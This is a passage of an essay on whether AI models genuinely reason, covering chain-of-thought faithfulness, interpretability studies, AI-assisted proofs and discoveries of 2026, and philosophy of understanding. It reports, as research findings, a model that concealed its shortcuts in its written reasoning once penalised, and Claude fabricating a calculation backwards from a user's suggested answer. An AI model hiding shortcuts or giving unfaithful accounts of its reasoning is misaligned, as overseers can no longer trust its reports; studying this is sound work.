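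The run was small, its model did not go into any product, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. But a developer who penalised selfish or crude moral reasoning in a chain of thought could plausibly get the same result, with a model that writes nobler reasons and makes the same choices.

### Approximate retrieval or human-like reasoning

Kambhampati's explanation is that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which he told Quanta Magazine lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model has been trained on vast numbers of worked solutions, and its intermediate text makes it more likely to produce a similar solution. That text doesn't have to make sense to help, just as a person might mumble a few words to jog their memory.

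Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tentatively express this idea as a condition on the extra text:

P(solution | task + extra text) > P(solution | task)

Training favours any text that satisfies this inequality, whether or not a person could follow it. They cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose intermediate text mixed English and Chinese, and whose answers became less accurate when it was trained to write readable English. In another of the group's studies, people who saw a model's intermediate text became more likely to accept its wrong answers, so the text can mislead users even if it improves the model's answers.

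Other experiments fit this view. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes a small model that learned to transform words by shifting or rotating their letters. It failed when the words were slightly longer or shorter than those in its training data, and added or removed letters to fit the familiar pattern. But a model trained only on letter puzzles has little to generalise from, so this is weak evidence about models trained on much of the internet.

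Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds nearly the opposite view. When asked whether his company's proof about the famous open problem of unit distances had relied on tools outside the chain of thought, he replied that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He told Quanta that anyone could read the chain of thought. However, OpenAI had released a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model. The summary can show that the argument is sound, but not which steps in the original text led the model to it.

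Melanie Mitchell takes a more modest position. She told Quanta that writing out reasoning improves answers, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and much of it isn't useful. Her view fits the experiments best. Irrelevant text can help, which counts against Bubeck's view as a general account. But changing a high-scoring step in a maths solution changes the answer, which is hard to explain if the words only help the model recall what it has learned.

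Part of the disagreement is about the word "reasoning". *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps people take is itself reasoning, since it can produce new information. On this view, Kambhampati could be right about how models generate text, and Bubeck could also be right to call the result reasoning. They would still disagree about when a model is likely to fail, because retrieval should become less reliable as problems become less like the training data.

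### Looking inside the network

Researchers can bypass the written text by examining the network's activity. A model usually represents a concept, such as Texas, as a pattern across many units, not in a single one. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. A common way of studying features has three steps:

1. Train a second program to break the network's activity down into features, and work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it.
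2. For a particular prompt, trace which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to the answer.
3. Suppress a feature or replace it with another, and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

In March 2025, Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore combined two facts without writing down the intermediate step, that Dallas is in Texas.

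A medical example is closer to scientific reasoning. The prompt described a pregnant woman with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named the condition. Suppressing them made the model suggest a symptom of a different illness. This looks like genuine abduction, since the model inferred a diagnosis that explained the symptoms and used it to choose what to check for next.

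The same study also found a case in which the model worked backwards from a suggested answer. The researchers asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and added that they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. This looked like an ordinary calculation, but the model's internal activity showed that it had started from the suggested 4 and found the cosine that would produce it. The researchers studied a simplified copy of the network, however, and said that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

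Brauer and colleagues used a simpler method to find out what their models computed at the dots. They took the network's internal state at each layer and applied the final operation that normally turns such a state into a next-token prediction. To find the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for example, a model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them. In such questions, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, it had usually recalled both numbers, but their sum did not appear.

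To check that these states affected the answer, the researchers copied them from one question to another. In one test, the model had to add a given number to a remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death. Copying only the states at the dots raised the answer to the question they came from from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The states at the dots therefore contributed to the answer, but they were not the only influence.

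They also looked inside DeepSeek V3 as it wrote out its reasoning about the equations. Each intermediate value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it down. On this task at least, the written steps seem to match steps in the model's computation. Zhao and colleagues found a direction in a network's activity that separates the written steps a model uses from those it doesn't. Pushing the activity in that direction could make the model use a self-check it would otherwise have ignored and correct its mistake.

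*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that models trusted sources more when these described their methods in a scientific style, but trusted impossible statistics about as much as valid ones. The four models in one comparison, including versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus, did this with reasoning switched on or off, so their written reasoning did not correct the weakness. Their scores on an index of trust never differed by more than 0.03 between impossible and valid statistics.

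The internal evidence on moral reasoning is much thinner. Some comes from ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what stops working. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schacht and Lanquillon that used ablation to identify specialised clusters of neurons for moral foundations, which are broad categories of moral concern such as care and fairness. If disabling a cluster affects how a model handles fairness, the model has some internal basis for the concept, but it may not weigh fairness sensibly against other considerations. A better test would follow a single case, for instance by suppressing whatever represents the father's confusion and checking whether the model still treats his fall as urgent.

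Methods that read a model's internal activity may soon matter more, because developers are looking for ways to let models reason without writing out their steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that works outside the usual sequential chain of thought.

### People also invent reasons

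One objection to much of this evidence is that people also give false accounts of their own reasoning. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. The shoppers were much like the models that favoured option (A) and gave other reasons.

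Jonathan Haidt found something similar in moral judgement. He and his colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and are glad they did. Most people condemned it at once. When an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out the harms they mentioned, many still insisted that it was wrong but could not explain why. Haidt concluded in 2001 that moral judgements mostly come from quick intuitions, and that people usually reason afterwards to justify them. Critics have since replied that many participants doubted that the affair would be harmless, which would mean they did have a reason for condemning it.

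Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku also misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. The network estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The method it had actually used still produced the correct sum.

The objection therefore succeeds against the argument that a model isn't reasoning because its explanation is inaccurate. A shopper who is wrong about why she chose some stockings may still reason well about chemistry. But the objection doesn't make a model's explanation better evidence, because it gives equally good grounds to distrust people's explanations.

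The comparison also fits explanations given afterwards better than it fits a chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson only about explanations after the fact, which they distinguish from the text a model produces before it answers. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so those reasons could not have affected the choice. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, and experimenters can test whether it did by editing the text.

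## Discoveries made with AI, and what they show about reasoning

A discovery is in one respect easier to interpret than a chain of thought, because the model cannot have copied an answer that nobody knew. If the answer is a proof, anyone can also check the steps without knowing what happened inside the network. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. Their discoveries in other fields are fewer and more disputed.

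### Proofs in mathematics and computer science

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It was the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

A month later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that month, in *New Math from OpenAI*, that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

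On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The solver has to say whether any assignment meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, allowed for faster methods but said that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm needs, apart from smaller factors, only

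2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)) steps

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.32 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So although the refutation changes what theorists believe about computation, it doesn't speed up any actual program.

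Anthropic published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens.

In late November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the 1970s. The question concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, partly because the minus signs let many terms cancel. The proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent, as Scott Aaronson explained that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.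 Fortnow called it the year's most important result in the field so far.

### How Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One way to count them is the von Mangoldt sum ψ(X), which adds log p for every power of a prime p up to X. For X = 10 the prime powers are 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7, so the sum is 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7 ≈ 7.8. For large X the sum is close to X, and the hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error:

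|ψ(X) − X| ≤ C × √X × (log X)²

Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, counts the points on a curve over a number system with q elements. Call the number of points N. Stepanov constructed a function that is zero at every one of these points M times over, in the way that (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N × M ≤ D. In simplified form, the method produces a function with a degree of about qM + Cq, which gives

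N ≤ q + Cq/M

If q is 10,000 and M is 10, the error could be as large as 1,000C. If M is 100 (√q), the error is at most 100C, or C√q, which is the kind of limit the hypothesis requires. The proof works because the zeros repeat so many times.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. A function is zero M times at a point when the function and its first M − 1 derivatives are all zero there, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. In a statement in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes Claude's substitute, a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift replaces one repetition, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge thought this line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and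 then asked what other length it could be. In Stepanov's argument, the zeros also have to repeat about √q times.

Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques from a simpler problem and guided the work to a setting where they might apply. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". The proof was therefore a collaboration, but by his account Claude supplied many of the decisive steps as well as routine ones.

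Claude had also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis before. In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version to try. The hypothesis, in its original form, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude's attempt raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution, but it was solved three months later.

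### New ideas and recombined ones

Mathematicians have found much earlier human work in these proofs. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Terence Tao had a similar first impression (2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He also wrote that a new Navier–Stokes proof, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster produced with heavy use of AI, followed one of the paths that experts had expected to work. The proof builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows that an exact one lies nearby. In September, Tao had described an earlier result by the same pair as pushing an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa further than its inventors had.

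So most of the ideas in the proof came from people. But people also prove theorems by combining old ideas, and the hard part can be seeing which ones fit together. Nobody seems to have suggested a chain of √X theta lifts before, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers who checked the proof, also refer to its "new ideas". Chen and colleagues found that models proposing research ideas tried to connect separate lines of work far more often than people did. This tendency produces many weak proposals when ideas are hard to test. It may be an advantage in mathematics, where a bad combination soon leads to a step that fails.

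How new the ideas are will be clearer once people understand the proofs, and some are much better understood than others. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. By the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had also worked through a proof of that hypothesis, which is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is at the other extreme, consisting of 17 million lines of computer code. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

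Rubinstein (2026) began a readable account, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of November 22 reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright.

Slow understanding matters because famous problems are valuable mainly for the ideas people develop while solving them. The Navier–Stokes result, for example, will not change how meteorologists forecast the weather. Tao warned a few days before OpenAI's announcement that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

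### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Explaining a past event from its traces is called abduction, and Claude has solved at least one well-known puzzle this way. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which many websites and devices now use to sign data. Each curve depends on a "seed", a 20-byte string that a program scrambles to get one of the numbers in the curve's equation. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Their unexplained origin worried some cryptographers for decades, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

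One main hypothesis was that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. The other was that Jerry Solinas, a long-serving employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He recalled something like this but had forgotten the wording. Searchers therefore tried phrases, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer.

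*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the passphrase story. Claude found a third explanation in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which someone had started with the time on the computer's clock.

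If this hypothesis is right, starting drand48 at the right second, taking its output 20 bytes at a time, and discarding any seed that gives an invalid curve should produce exactly the published seeds. Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the program and confirmed in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that it does, with starting times in 1997 and 1998.

Luck cannot explain the match. The generator's internal state is 48 bits long, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ different 20-byte strings, while 2¹⁶⁰ such strings exist. If a seed came from a scrambled joke, the chance that drand48 could produce it at all would be

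2⁴⁸ / 2¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻¹¹², or about 1 in 5 × 10³³

Because several seeds match, the clock explanation should now convince even someone who initially thought it a million times less likely than the joke. Outside mathematics, few inferences to the best explanation end with evidence this decisive.

Some questions about the curves remain. The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda could not find the rule that removed the rest. Someone could also have started the program at many different times and kept a convenient result, but two years contain only about 63 million seconds, which gives far fewer chances to find a rare weakness than a free choice among 2¹⁶⁰ strings. The hypothesis that someone chose the seeds to weaken the curves is now much less plausible, and it is no longer needed to explain where the seeds came from.

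The case shows that a model can escape what van Fraassen called the best of a bad lot. People had spent years looking for the best phrase, but the answer was not a phrase. It is harder to say how much credit Claude deserves. The employee's decision to leave out the passphrase story may have helped, although Claude had probably read about it in training. Using random numbers from a clock is a fairly obvious idea to a programmer, so the achievement may have been to take it seriously and work out the details, which a few lines of code could then confirm.

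### Two discoveries in biology

Biologists can seldom confirm a finding quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have adapted to edit genes. The agents had noticed a pattern in DNA that seems to be real and interesting, but as of early October nobody knew what the system does, and a hypothesis about its function would need laboratory tests.

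Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger role in steering the search than Anthropic's account suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

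If Anthropic is right and nobody steered the agents, two groups searched similar data and independently found the same thing. The discovery would be less original but good evidence of the agents' ability, because they would have picked out something that specialists also thought important. If people told the agents where to look, much of the judgement behind the discovery came from specialists. A complete record of the prompts and the search would help decide between these accounts.

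Google's AI co-scientist raises a similar question with better laboratory evidence. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Juraj Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) describes how several agents built on Gemini 2.0 propose hypotheses, criticise them, and rank them in a tournament of simulated debates. Some of the drugs the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. It also suggested targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at some of these reduced signs of scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

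In the most discussed test, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA, which move between bacteria inside virus-like particles, get into distantly related species. The team had spent years working out that the particles take tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria, but had not yet published this. The co-scientist ranked the same hypothesis first after two days.

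The system had not read the answer, but New Scientist pointed out in March 2025, in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, that the team had given it a closely related paper of their own from 2023, which described how the particles steal tails. When they wrote it, the researchers thought that a particle could take a tail only from a virus in the same cell. The system may have found the right answer because it ignored this restriction, which had held the experts back. Penadés said the pieces were all in the literature and the system had put them together. Combining them is a real scientific skill, but a smaller step than a decade of experiments would suggest. A specialist also told the magazine that the drugs for liver scarring were already well known to work.

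### What a checked proof establishes

For many of the mathematical results, nobody has to trust the company that announced them. Their proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks on Alpöge's code:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had examined this statement before anyone had a proof.
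- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly this statement, and not an easier one with a similar name.
- The proof is valid according to several separately written checking programs, so a bug in one of them cannot explain the result.

Rubinstein's own check covered 1,484,729 definitions and theorems, and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

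A proof like this is a rare exception to the facsimile problem. A text that has the form of a valid proof at every step is a valid proof, whereas a moral argument can have the form of good reasoning and still be bad. The polish of the model's English has no bearing on whether the proof is valid. Anyone who doubts that the model can do mathematics has to explain how it produced over a million correct and connected steps.

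When a computer checks a proof, it verifies only the formal version. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October that the Lean proof OpenAI released for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written one. If they are right, the computer's check of the Lean proof is no evidence that the written proof is sound. Only about 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with code for a computer to check, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project noted in November.

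A proof also doesn't show how many other attempts failed. Measuring that requires a list of problems drawn up beforehand. OpenAI's 4,000 problems are such a list, though the 9% includes partial progress and depends on how hard the problems were. An earlier list has more detailed results. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. These improvements were easier to obtain than the results of late 2026. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of the 23 with some work.

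### Mossel's objection

Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims that models have derived new science are not yet scientific, because nobody could refute them. Outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether a finding is new. Companies keep updating their models, so nobody can repeat the experiment. They seldom publish the conversations between researcher and model, which might show that the researcher had the key idea. They also report successes without the failures.

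The objection about novelty is much weaker for famous problems. Thousands of mathematicians have wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and anyone who found one would have had every reason to announce it. It is implausible that the training data contained a complete proof that nobody had noticed. The objection is stronger for the less famous problems among OpenAI's 372, where an old paper in another field may contain the answer under a different name. It is strongest in biology, where unpublished findings are common, as the Copenhagen dispute shows.

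Success on famous problems also answers part of the complaint that a company can make its model look better than it is by trying everything and reporting only what worked. People had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test for AI, and Mowshowitz reports that just a week before the proof appeared, forecasters expected one around 2035.

Mossel's other points still stand. Alpöge's account of who had which idea is candid and detailed, but it is one participant's recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude. The claim that the 3-SAT result involved "no human input" comes from the company itself, and outsiders cannot use the model. When rumours spread among mathematicians about the origins of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the company denied all the allegations, but a denial cannot settle the question as a full transcript could. The closest thing to a replication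 is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month, which one lucky run would not easily explain.

### Why the discoveries look better than the tests

It seems odd that models can prove the Riemann hypothesis when agents ignored evidence in most of their records and models almost never predicted a null result. This is partly because the weaker findings mostly come from older models, from 2024 and 2025, when AI was making small improvements to known results in mathematics. But in Shi and colleagues' records, models from 2026 still revised only some of their contradicted research ideas, so age doesn't fully explain the difference.

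Easy checking probably explains more. Developers can reward a model for correct proofs in training, and the model or its scaffold can discard bad attempts later. This fits Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval. He told Quanta Magazine that where answers can be checked, a model only has to combine familiar steps into a plausible solution, which something else can then verify.

Checking also makes repeated attempts worthwhile, even when success is rare. A model that solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 independent attempts, and a reliable checker will pick out the right answer. The same model would seem much more capable in mathematics, where answers can often be checked quickly, than in a field where each test takes a month. The seeds case and the CRISPR-like system both fit this pattern. The first was a historical question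 with an instant check, while nobody could look up the function of the second.

Still, persistence and checking are not a full explanation. Blind search would never find a chain of a million valid steps, because there are too many possible wrong turns. The model has to choose promising steps far more often than it would by chance. Kambhampati's stitching would have to be so flexible, on problems so unlike any in the training data, that it is hard to say how it would differ from mathematical reasoning.

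It may nevertheless be a different skill from judging evidence. In mathematics a single counterexample disproves a claim, whereas a scientist has to decide how much a surprising result should count and whether the instrument was at fault. Mowshowitz's post gives an example of the difference. Before the announcement, someone asked Claude how likely such an effort was to prove the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days. Claude said 0.05%, and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Looking back, it said its biggest mistake was failing to consider why anyone would be asking, since the question itself was evidence that a proof might already exist.

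One forecast proves little, and most human forecasters were wrong as well. A better test would ask the strongest models of late 2026 to identify the unknown ions and molecules that earlier agents failed to identify, once with a program that tells them when an answer is wrong and once without. If they do well only with the program, easy checking explains most of their success. If they do well both times, the earlier findings that models ignore evidence apply mainly to older models.

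## Whether genuine reasoning needs understanding or feeling

Even if the strongest models identified the ions and molecules that earlier agents missed, with no program to tell them when they were wrong, some philosophers would deny that the models reason as scientists do, because a scientist also has to understand the subject. Philosophers set further requirements for moral reasoning. Some require a grasp of why an act is right, others the right motive for doing it, and others the capacity to feel pain.

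### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt treats understanding a theory as a skill. Roughly, scientists understand a theory if they can see what it implies in a situation without doing the exact calculation. For example, someone who understands the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will make the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. A student who can only put numbers into the gas equation may get the right pressure without seeing why it rose.

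*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) turns this idea into a sufficient condition for machine understanding. A machine has understood a theory if it can recognise such consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context. It would also be enough for the machine to pass its understanding on to a human expert. Claude may have passed on a little understanding when its chain of theta lifts first astonished Alpöge and then seemed obvious to him. Most of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not yet given anyone such understanding, but that doesn't show that Claude lacks it, because neither condition is meant to be necessary.

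In 2024, Kristian Barman, de Regt and two colleagues proposed a benchmark of scientific understanding for people and machines. It would test whether they can retrieve information, arrange it into an explanation, and work out what would happen under different circumstances. For the salt problem, the questions might be "What colour does potassium turn a flame?", "Why did the student not see it?" and "What would the student have seen through window glass?"

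On this account, understanding consists entirely of such abilities, so the network that predicted orbits but not forces lacked it. A model that could answer enough unfamiliar "what if" questions would have understanding, however strange its inner workings.

Critics think the inner workings matter. According to *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), human understanding relies on simple models, clear causes and little data. The survey also mentions an old complaint that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate without giving them conceptual understanding. If the complaint is fair, even excellent prediction is not enough for understanding. De Regt's supporters could reply that physicists who have worked with the theory for years can often tell roughly what will happen before they calculate, and that understanding the theory means being able to do this.

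### Signs of understanding inside a model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for understanding in models' internal mechanisms. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. A model might connect different descriptions of one thing, connect concepts into facts, or connect many facts through a principle.

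Their example of the first is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present. When researchers at Anthropic set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. The feature therefore affected what the model wrote, as a concept should.

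The best example of a principle is the general method that small networks found for modular addition. One network, whose numbers wrapped around at 113, treated each number as a turn around a circle with 113 steps. To add 55 and 71, it turned 55 steps and then another 71. That makes 126 steps, which is one full circle plus 13, so the answer is 13. The network combined the two turns with a formula from trigonometry, in which a and b are the angles:

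cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

On a single circle, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score almost as well as the right answer, 13. The network used five circles turning at different speeds, so only the right answer scored well on all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz think this circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. A sceptic could object that a pocket calculator also has a general method of adding, and hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. Unlike the calculator, the network found its method by itself, by compressing examples into a rule, but it is debatable whether how a system acquired its method affects what it understands now.

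Large models contain both good and crude mechanisms, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". In one study they cite, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could outweigh that circuit. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruit. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation. A reasoning model may be able to do some of this in its chain of thought, however, and much of Beckmann and Queloz's evidence comes from small networks and older models.

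They conclude that models have some real understanding, but that a right answer doesn't show whether that understanding produced it. The answer therefore deserves less trust than the same answer from a person who thinks in a more unified way.

### Whether a careless process can justify a result

Ríos-García and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their records of agents that ignored evidence. They argue that whether anyone is justified in believing a result depends on the process that produced it. An agent that overlooks contrary evidence may still be right, but nobody knows how it will do on the next problem. They add that peer review, replication and reputation constrain human scientists but not agents.

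In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a different account of justification, called reliabilism, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman was writing about processes in a person's own mind, but in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) he also judged social practices by how well they lead people to the truth. A reliabilist can therefore ask whether the agent and the laboratory's checks together tend to produce true beliefs.

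Suppose an agent names the right ion in half of its runs, and a chemist then performs a test that passes 98% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. (These figures are made up.) The share of accepted answers that are right is

0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 98%

The laboratory has good grounds to believe an accepted answer, no matter how carelessly the agent reached it. For the same reason, a mathematician can rely on a proof that Lean has checked.

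But the check has to be good at catching this agent's mistakes. If a second model replaces the chemist and passes 60% of the wrong answers because it makes similar mistakes, only 62% of accepted answers are right. This is a realistic risk, since Song and colleagues found that leading models often gave the same wrong answers to hard questions. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that checks will need people who understand the science until someone can independently confirm that AI is reliable. It warns that a scientific community could accumulate impressive knowledge while losing the ability to challenge it.

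The two positions are closer than they look. Ríos-García and colleagues say that the process that *generated* a result cannot justify it, which leaves room for a later check to do so. Goldman also added a condition that supports their criticism of agents: a belief is not justified if another reliable process available to the believer would have led them to drop it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a spectrum that ruled out its answer, an isopropyl ester, and using that evidence properly would have led it to a different one, so its conclusion was unjustified even on Goldman's theory.

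Disagreement remains about whether to accept unchecked answers from an agent with a good record. A reliabilist may accept them, but must say which record counts. An agent could be right 95% of the time about common ions and 40% of the time about ions with similar reactions. The same process can be reliable under one description and unreliable under another, which philosophers call the generality problem. When a case is unlike those in the record, evidence of careful reasoning is one of the few things a reliabilist can use to judge the answer.

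### Moral understanding and the right reasons

Ethics has no equivalent of the chemist's test. The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is right from understanding why it is. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) lists the abilities that Hills's 2009 account requires for understanding. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, both in the original case and in similar ones.

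Take the woman whose father fell on the stairs and twice asked her what day it was. If a friend tells her to get him to a doctor tonight without explaining why, she may know what she should do. If she understands why, she can also see that the repeated question would be weaker evidence of a new injury had he been asking it for years.

Researchers can test models for all of these abilities, and they partly do so when they change the details of a case. Semler points out that none of the abilities seems to need consciousness. One objection is that the list leaves out what people learn from experience. Someone whose closest friend has betrayed them may understand something about betrayal that no explanation conveys. Still, people often get good advice from friends who have never faced the same problem.

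*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises an argument by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser that deploying fully autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as people do, because a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They compare the weapons to a racist who joins a just war in order to kill people he hates, and to a sociopath who is unmoved by killing. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, even if he attacked only legitimate targets. Purves and his colleagues accept that much better results could outweigh this objection.

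One reply is that real soldiers also have mixed motives. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reason. The argument may justify using the weapon, but it assumes that the weapon has no moral reasons of its own.

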